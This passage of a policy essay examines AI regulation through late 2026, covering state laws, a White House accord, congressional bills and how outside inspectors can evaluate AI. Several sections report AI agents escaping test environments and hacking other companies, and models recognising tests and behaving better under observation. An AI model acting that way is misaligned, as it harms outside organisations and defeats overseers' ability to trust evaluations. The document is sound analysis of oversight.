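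The group did not endorse any bill, but Wiener had already introduced SB 53 in January, mainly to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing centre. In July he added duties to publish and report that followed the group's recommendations. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final votes, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and release a report with each new frontier model. They have fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or twenty-four hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for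 each violation.

This was much faster than the British reform of embryo research, which took eight years from the appointment of Mary Warnock's committee to an act of Parliament. The Church Committee is a poorer comparison because it could issue subpoenas and read secret files, and it revealed facts that nobody outside the agencies knew, whereas the California group mostly collected public evidence and suggested principles. The group's contribution was political. The governor who had blocked the first bill had chosen the experts himself, so he could sign a bill based on their advice without seeming to give in.

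The compromise produced a weaker law. The working group had recommended outside assessment, but SB 53 only requires companies to disclose how far they use it. Companies do not need state approval for a model, and no new agency exists to check whether their published plans are adequate. Terry Moe would have expected roughly this result from a bargain with opponents. The working group's influence is also hard to judge, since Wiener could have written a narrower bill after the veto without its help.

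New York struck a similar bargain after its legislature had voted. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in June 2025, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it along California's lines. The agreement dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum penalty for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million. It kept a seventy-two-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee AI developers. California has no office with that job. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

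The main threat to both laws comes from the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override state AI laws, and a draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan included a clause to do so. Transformer reports that the clause was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

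### The White House Accord

The newest arrangement has no statute or agency behind it. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives reports from all three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The first layer includes keeping models from hacking into systems in unintended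 ways, a response to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

Trump compared the agreement to a constitution and told reporters that it was morally binding, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The agreement created no legal duties, though it acknowledged that legislators might eventually want to write its measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

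Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It was given 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, a deadline that would fall around the start of February 2027 (AFP, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, so he oversees AI companies for a president whose intelligence agencies want to use their models.

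The Accord originally had no dates. The task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Give some of its own staff the job of watching over model safety |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
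| End of 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

The last item is worded more softly. In the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, the companies committed to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet.

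The dates are an improvement because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also set their own minimum standards, and each will choose and pay its own auditor. Commercial ethics boards in medicine have the same conflict of interest, but a researcher who needs federal money cannot do without a board. An AI company that ignored the Accord would lose some goodwill at the White House, which may matter a great deal under this president but not at all under the next.

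### What each kind of foundation has kept

| Foundation | Existence | Powers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute: EU, California, New York | All three laws remain; New York's starts in January 2027 | EU powers over general-purpose models began on time; other EU duties came late; New York cut its law before it started | The EU has begun to question companies; the state laws have little record yet |
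| Executive decision: UK, US | Both institutes remain, under new names | Neither could compel a company, and neither can now | The UK institute has kept its influence; the US centre still tests but publishes much less |
| Voluntary agreement: White House Accord | Ten weeks old | None | The first deadlines fall on 31 December |

Statutes have so far protected powers better than executive decisions have, mainly because the two institutes created by executive decision had no powers to protect. The British and American institutes began in the same month with similar tasks and no statute. Three years later, the British institute advises the prime minister, while its American counterpart has no permanent director. Legal form can't explain this difference. British ministers wanted their institute's work and funded it, whereas the White House had other sources of advice and found some of the American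 body's publications inconvenient. A statute might have narrowed the gap, but the British institute shows that a testing body can do well without one while the government values its work.

Three years is too short to show that any of these bodies is durable. If three new agencies each had a 4 per cent risk of closing every year, as in Lewis's American data, all three would still be open after three years about 69 per cent of the time. At half that risk, the figure is 83 per cent. The British, American and European bodies would therefore probably have survived whether they were fragile or fairly robust. By Carpenter and Lewis's two main estimates, the institutes founded in 2023 will be most at risk in 2028 or 2035.

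## Whether a comparable policy window for AI is open in late 2026

At the end of 2026 Congress was closer to creating a committee of inquiry on AI than to creating a regulator. Such a committee needs much less agreement than a law that lets the government stop a dangerous model. The public was worried, several proposals were ready or nearly ready, and a new majority was due to take over on 3 January 2027. But no investigation had proved wrongdoing like that of the 1970s, few Republicans had put their names to a strong bill, and President Trump had preferred a voluntary accord to a statute.

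### Incidents, resignations and calls for rules

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. The change was most noticeable in the statements and actions of Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI.

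Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a press release from the congressman's office, describes one such case, in which a system escaped during an internal evaluation and compromised a third party without human direction. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a law to monitor how well the most advanced systems can do AI research by themselves. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

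Some of the warnings came from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned of an industry-wide rush towards self-improving systems that could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist there, responded that he put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Senator Ruben Gallego's office cited both in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that one of them blamed the dismissals on their concern for safety.

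Company leaders also asked for rules. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to President Biden's Commerce Secretary, argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) that such warnings from an industry should end the debate over whether government should act. She is right that such requests are unusual, but there are precedents. In the 1970s, biologists asked for limits on genetic engineering, and telephone companies wanted legal cover before they would tap lines. Both groups had good reasons, and both preferred rules that suited them. A company's request for regulation is therefore some evidence of danger, but legislators still need to judge the particular rules it wants.

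### How the evidence compares with 1975

The Church Committee could prove its case from the agencies' own files. The abuses it documented had already happened, and they were deliberate and in many cases illegal. Even a senator who doubted the proposed remedy would have found it hard to dispute the harm.

Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement that nobody can check against a record, because the event has never happened, and other experts give much higher or lower figures. Gallego argued that Congress need not settle such disagreements before acting, which is reasonable, since governments prepare for many disasters they cannot quantify. But legislators still have no culprit or victim to point to, because Coxon warned about harm that companies might cause, while Peter Buxtun's documents on the Tuskegee study showed what doctors had already done.

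The escapes are stronger evidence than the forecasts because they happened and affected outsiders. But the companies learned of them first and decided what to disclose, which gave them a head start in explaining the failures. In Birkland's account, sudden events normally remove that advantage. The incidents also look more like accidents than crimes, and so far they have not produced the anger that followed Tuskegee. An accident can still lead to regulation, though, and the next one might be much worse.

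Estimates of danger can also change, and falling estimates helped defeat the recombinant DNA bills. The trend in AI has so far been the opposite, with more capable models and more disclosed incidents during 2026. A law could lose support if 2027 brings few incidents, even if the risk has not fallen.

The affair most like those of 1975 concerns computer chips. In December, committees of both chambers questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed despite American export controls. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) records that both Democrats and Republicans, including the chairmen of three House committees, demanded answers. The affair involves specific people, witnesses and a possible breach of existing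 law. Kingdon's idea of spillover suggests that it could help AI legislation, but the affair mainly supports tighter control of chip exports and gives legislators little information about whether a model is safe.

### What the polls measure

A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 per cent of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). It also found that 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

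The 91 per cent figure is of limited use because someone who wants warning labels on chatbots and someone who wants to ban superintelligence can both support "guardrails". The word doesn't specify what people would have to give up, which agency would be in charge or what powers it would have. A question about slowing AI down is a stricter test because it mentions something people would have to give up. A poll commissioned by Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Even then, respondents did not have to choose between a slowdown and other things they might want, such as cheaper electricity.

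The share of Americans with a highly favourable opinion of the FBI fell from 84 per cent in 1965 to 37 per cent in 1975, according to Gallup. Because Gallup repeated the same question, its polls are better evidence of a change in opinion than a single poll on AI can be. But they did not measure what Americans wanted Congress to do about the FBI.

Intelligence reform wasn't the public's priority in the 1970s either. In 1974, Gallup's respondents named the high cost of living as the country's main problem far more often than anything else. Congress created the intelligence committees anyway, so supporters of AI legislation don't need voters to rank it first, but they do need legislators who will spend time on it while voters care more about something else.

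Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major issue in the 2026 campaign across the country. But News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election concerned electricity bills, and called it relatively toothless. Candidates can campaign on AI by attacking data centres for raising power bills, and winning on that issue does not commit them to testing AI models.

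### The elections of 1974 and 2026

In November 1974, three months after Nixon resigned, the Democrats gained 49 House seats, giving them two-thirds of that chamber. They also had about 60 of the 100 senators. The newcomers helped remove three House committee chairmen in January 1975, which weakened the rule that the longest-serving member kept the post. In March the Senate lowered the threshold for ending debate from two-thirds of those voting to 60 senators.

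The Democrats already controlled Congress in 1974, whereas in 2026 they took both chambers from the Republicans. In a letter of 19 November, Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) said they would likely hold up to 56 Senate seats, after wins in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. With 56 seats, they would need four Republican votes to end debate on a bill and eleven to override a veto. From January they can issue subpoenas without Republican votes, so investigating will be easier than passing laws.

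Bipartisan work on AI before the election had gone badly. In mid-September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The same day, Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing party leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Two weeks later, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. In *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, Nix (2026) found little agreement on what to do.

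The Democrats also disagree with each other. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between members who would compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping rules. In September, Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place (Associated Press, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). The CIA charter of 1980 failed partly because some critics wanted more restrictions and others wanted fewer, and a broad AI bill could fail in the same way.

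### A committee, a joint committee or a commission

Gallego asked the leaders of both parties to set up a Senate select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress. He wanted it to have members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation. On 29 September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a similar committee to coordinate policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado put the idea to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen.

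Van Hollen replied by proposing a joint House and Senate committee that would hear from a range of experts and draft bipartisan legislation (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He also wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also favours a joint committee, arguing in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that the danger from automated AI research is too urgent to leave to ordinary procedure.

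Baird, a senior fellow at the same think tank, would rather have a commission. Its members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, representatives of the public interest and independent experts. They would have six months to produce a first report on four questions:

- what the federal government should do and what abilities it lacks
- what developers and users of AI are responsible for, and how to enforce it
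- how companies, agencies and allies should share information
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China

A Senate committee is the easiest of these to create because only one chamber has to agree, although opponents might try to block a vote. A joint committee needs both chambers, and a commission with outside members and its own budget normally needs the President's signature too. Baird wrote in October and hoped for results by spring, but if Congress created the commission in January 2027, its first report would not arrive until July.

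Baird's main precedent, the commission on the September 2001 attacks, supports only part of the argument. Congress adopted much of the commission's advice about the intelligence agencies but refused to reform its own oversight committees. That reform would have required committee chairmen to give up power, which a commission can recommend but not compel.

Hickenlooper suggested that a select committee could "complement" existing ones, and Gallego asked for recommendations. Neither request includes the authority over bills and budgets that made the Senate intelligence committee of 1976 more than an inquiry. A strong joint committee also carries risks. The joint committee on atomic energy, which Congress had from 1946, could write legislation and greatly influenced the industry. Critics came to see it as a promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977, in the middle of the reform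 wave.

### Who has jurisdiction over AI

Van Hollen argues for a joint committee on the grounds that AI concerns every standing committee in the Senate, but each of those committees can use the same fact to claim part of the subject. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework in October, which includes a role for federal testing. In the House, the Science Committee has advanced a bill on the federal testing centre, while the chairman of Energy and Commerce, Brett Guthrie, supports a "kill switch" for models that go out of control. The Nvidia inquiry involves at least four committees across the two chambers.

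The contest for majority leader has turned this into a choice between two methods. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish rules quickly. Schumer's spokesman said Schumer had worked for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January. Van Hollen complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier". By 23 November, a public count showed 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen, three opposed to Schumer but not backing anyone else, and 31 undecided or unclear.

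Schumer's method is less likely to start a fight with committee chairmen, as happened in 1976, but it may produce several narrow bills from committees with different interests. A new committee could consider the subject as a whole, but it would have to persuade the same chairs to bring its proposals to a vote. The 1976 reformers overcame this obstacle by setting fixed deadlines for each committee to report, and a leader of either faction could seek similar deadlines.

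### Earlier panels that produced no regulator

Congress has studied AI several times. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The commission's final report, in 2021, dealt mainly with how to stay ahead of China. Schumer later held a series of private forums with company leaders and experts, which led to a Senate road map in 2024. The road map set priorities for innovation, national security, jobs and cyber risks, but left legislation to the committees.

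The House had its own task force, with 24 members from 20 committees. PYMNTS reported that its leaders, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte, later drafted a package of measures on AI standards, research, government use, workers, crime and education. None of these panels led to a national AI regulator.

The earlier panels had different tasks, so their record does not prove that another panel would waste time, although it is often taken that way. The security commission wanted faster development, and the House task force sought measures that both parties could accept. They also produced people who knew the subject, especially Obernolte, who later wrote the first serious federal bill on frontier models. A new panel is more likely to produce a law if its founding resolution gives it subpoena power, a deadline and an explicit duty to propose legislation.

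Even opponents of strict rules will support a panel that only gives advice. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, backed a bill for a federal commission on AI ethics, according to News From The States. His support for an advisory body is weak evidence of how he would treat one that could do more than advise.

### The three bills

The original FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft of almost 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, as announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to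 the text from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The act would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also have displaced new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients.

By December Trahan had revised the bill, and Obernolte's name was no longer on it, although the two were still talking. There were also two stronger proposals. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and then a discussion draft. Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals.

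| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department, with powers for its AI testing centre |
| Who examines models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
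| Main control | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Government safety standards, before internal or public use |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions, such as hacking another company's systems. The testing centre could also require meaningful human oversight and limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how much the company puts into developing them. In practice, the centre could forbid fully automated AI research, a danger that no earlier American bill had addressed so directly.

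The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would begin only 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill after 20 July 2027, the delayed measures would start under the next president, who takes office in January 2029. That president would appoint the officials who write and enforce the first standards, and might have campaigned against such standards.

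All three bills also depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, is a target of the Nvidia inquiry. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has promised to investigate what he called a "corrupt abuse of power" by Lutnick and the department. Democrats would be giving the department power over the release of AI models while investigating how it treated the largest supplier of AI chips. The same power could be used to block a dangerous model or to punish a company the President disliked. A bill could reduce this risk by requiring published reasons and a quick court appeal. Jacobs's office promises due process, but the draft's supporters have concentrated more on giving the secretary enough power than on preventing its misuse.

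These bills have little time left, because all pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Their sponsors will then have to introduce them again. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that some Democrats feared Republicans would use the weeks before that date to pass their own bill, possibly one that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was drafting with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. That bill was reportedly far from agreed. Thune's involvement could matter more in 2027 than the detailed terms of the three bills, because the Democrats will need some Republican senators' votes to pass anything.

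### The case against acting now

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan for legislation in November as "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its own regulation, according to Axios. Large AI companies can afford auditors and lawyers, and strict rules may keep out smaller competitors. To meet this objection, the Great American AI Act applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, ArcaMax reported, though a fast-growing competitor could soon reach that threshold.

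Supporters of strong regulation have the opposite fear, that companies will obtain a weak law that prevents a better one. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. He favours strict rules, but the draft is concrete evidence for this fear. Terry Moe's theory suggests that both fears can be right, since a company may accept rules that burden its competitors while resisting rules that would constrain its own decisions.

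Another objection is that Congress might lock in rules before anyone understands the technology. The recombinant DNA guidelines soon proved too strict and hard to revise, and the drafters of the EU's AI Act hardly anticipated escaping agents. Jacobs answers that the SAFE AI Act can adapt because officials would write the detailed standards. This flexibility makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also lets a hostile administration weaken the standards without asking Congress. Schiff (2026) has a better reply to those who would simply wait, pointing out in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves and still has not corrected the result.

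The administration argues that heavy restrictions could make American companies less competitive, according to an article published by Rep. Lieu's office about a bipartisan kill-switch bill. Roll Call (2025) reported that Cruz's alternative, announced in September 2025, would let companies request exemptions from certain federal regulations for two years at a time. The competitiveness objection is strongest against measures that slow every American developer while Chinese ones continue, and weaker against testing, which might delay a release by weeks but prevent a failure that would set the industry back much further. A rule's effect on competitiveness depends on its design, and neither side has a good estimate of it.

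The dispute over state laws may be the hardest to settle. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told senators that "a patchwork of state regulations is anti-innovation", as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*. Companies would find one set of rules simpler than a different set in each state. But Bullock, who thought the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework yet proposed, concluded that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

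All three bills now leave stronger state laws in place. This makes the bills easier for Democrats to support, but many Republicans and companies wanted a federal law mainly to override those state laws. A similar dispute over local rules held up the recombinant DNA bills. A possible compromise would override state laws only where a federal standard is at least as strict and already in force. Companies would then have a reason to want the federal rules to start sooner.

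### How the politics differ from the 1970s

In 1975 Congress controlled the budgets of the agencies it was investigating. AI companies get most of their money elsewhere, so Congress can bind them only by passing a law, which gives the President much more influence over the outcome. Gerald Ford asked for an intelligence committee and a wiretap law, but Trump has so far relied on the companies' promises. He might still accept a law. Hashim and colleagues point out that Schiff's licence would in effect formalise how the administration already deals with new models.

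The parties are also further apart than in 1976. Leaders of both parties cosponsored the Senate resolution that year, whereas the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, though other Republicans have joined Democrats on narrower bills. Hickenlooper recommended a select committee partly as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", which gives Republicans little reason to help create it. Gallego's proposal for shared leadership would be a better start, and Frank Church's inquiry benefited from a similar effort to keep Republicans involved.

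Foreign rivalry is less new, since crises abroad had already made limits on the CIA less popular by 1980. But a rule against spying on American protesters did not help the Soviet Union, whereas a limit on developing AI might help China if China did not adopt one too. Baird and Van Hollen both want an agreement with China for this reason. Congress can urge the President to negotiate one but cannot negotiate one itself, so limits on development are harder to pass than duties to test models or report incidents.

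Private companies are easier to investigate in one respect. They cannot claim the President's right to withhold documents, and a 1978 law lets the Senate ask a court to enforce a subpoena against a private person. A select committee could therefore obtain the original records of the escapes and question the people who wrote them, including employees who believe their companies ignored warnings. It might find negligence, or that the companies acted responsibly and the danger is smaller than their critics think. Either result would give Congress better evidence than it has now. In the 1970s, seventeen months passed between a newspaper story and the Senate's vote to create a permanent committee. If a new inquiry began in January 2027 and took as long, the vote would come in June 2028, during a presidential election campaign, as it did in 1976.

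## Whether outsiders can inspect AI well enough and fast enough

A judge could review a wiretap application in 1979 because it named one person and one telephone line. An AI inspector has no single obvious thing to review, but could examine the training run that produces a model, the finished model, its deployment to customers, the company's safety process or the company's use of AI in its research. Companies hold nearly all the evidence about each of these.

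### Five possible units of review

| Unit of review | What an inspector would need to see | What current methods can reveal | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Records of computing power and data | The size of the project, before the model exists | What the model will be able to do |
| Model | A version without safeguards, and time to test it | Some dangerous abilities | Abilities the testers failed to bring out |
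| Deployment | Usage logs and incident records | Misuse and failures after release | Harm that nobody notices, and anything before release |
| Safety process | Internal documents and interviews with staff | Whether the company follows its own plan | Whether the plan is good enough |
| Internal use | Logs of what AI agents do, and access to unreleased models | How much research AI does and how closely people supervise it | Work that the company mislabels or leaves out |

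The finished model is the easiest of these to test, because an inspector can repeat the same test on a single version. But companies often update a model after release or connect it to new tools, and a model that can run code and search the web may do things it could not do by itself. A review that began only at release could also have come too late for the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, because they escaped from the companies' internal test environments.

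Auditing a company's safety process takes less work than inspecting the AI itself, because the auditor compares what the company did with what it promised. Federal officials have long supervised research ethics in roughly this way. They checked universities' paperwork but learned little about whether the universities' ethics review boards protected anyone.

A law can use more than one unit. A law that required both testing models before release and inspecting internal use throughout the year would cover most of the dangers in the table, but it would also require the most access.

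### What tests reveal and what they miss

The most direct tests of danger are experiments with people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one design in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The testers compare how often each group succeeds. Several companies have published safety frameworks that specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, so a bad result should affect whether they release the model.

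Testers can show that a model is capable of a dangerous task by getting it to complete the task, but a failure is harder to interpret, because they may have given the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Results also depend on how the work is judged. In 2025 the evaluation group METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model passed the projects' automated tests on about 38 per cent of them, but none of the passing solutions that METR's staff checked was good enough to use as written.

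Models can also recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well they could tell 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and ordinary use apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of such behaviour in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models behaved better when they identified a situation as a test, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

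By early 2026 the problem had begun to interfere with outside reviews. Apollo examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter's review of the published safety results, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model but argued that the company's process was "breaking down" and might not lead to the right decision on the next major version.

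Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced the car's emissions only while they ran. Researchers exposed the fraud by measuring cars on the road. AI models may also behave differently during tests, even if nobody intended it. Logs of real use can help reveal this, because a model is less likely to respond to real use as if it were a test. This is a good reason to give inspectors access to deployment and internal use, even if they already test the model.

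### What companies let outsiders see

In the autumn of 2026, METR was given extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning.

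An earlier review had the same limitation, even without redactions of that kind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as the company's own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from the reviewers, but the FISA Court's lawyers also questioned the government before each ruling and still missed facts that the FBI had left out.

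Even with good access, experts can draw different conclusions. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI itself caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. The disagreement concerns computing power. Researchers need it to try out their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy more. Tadepalli uses a model in which

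progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone, whether human or AI, raises the rate of progress by about 46 per cent, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles it. If computing power matters this much, limiting how much of it a company uses for research would slow progress considerably. A regulator would therefore write different rules depending on which explanation it accepted, and METR acknowledges that much of the evidence it saw could plausibly be read in several ways.

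Incident reports depend even more on the company, which has to notice an incident before it can report one. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank Institute for Progress, cites a Reuters story in which sources said that OpenAI had failed for a week to notice that one of its agents was hacking another company. In such a case, a legal deadline of fifteen days, or even one day, starts too late because it starts only after the company notices.

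Some companies have offered to disclose more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of its AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would be useful, but a company that volunteers them can also choose how to define them. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

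Definitions are a particular problem for computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log every job run on their chips, with its purpose, and let auditors check the log. In their example, a company that slows down cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing power. They concede that the basic scheme would not withstand serious cheating, but argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Nobody has yet shown this in a company that was trying to cheat.

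Somebody also has to decide which jobs count as capabilities research. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will sort such work perfectly, and would rather count too much as capabilities research than too little. That is sensible if the aim is to slow development, but it would discourage some safety work.

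### Thresholds based on computation

Legislators usually decide which models to regulate by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. For the main stage of training, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. It would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but fall below California's, which is 10²⁶.

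The method is popular because a company can do the calculation before training starts, when nobody can test the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Governor Newsom's working group, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advises legislators to allow for changes to the number, and for replacing the measure if it stops working.

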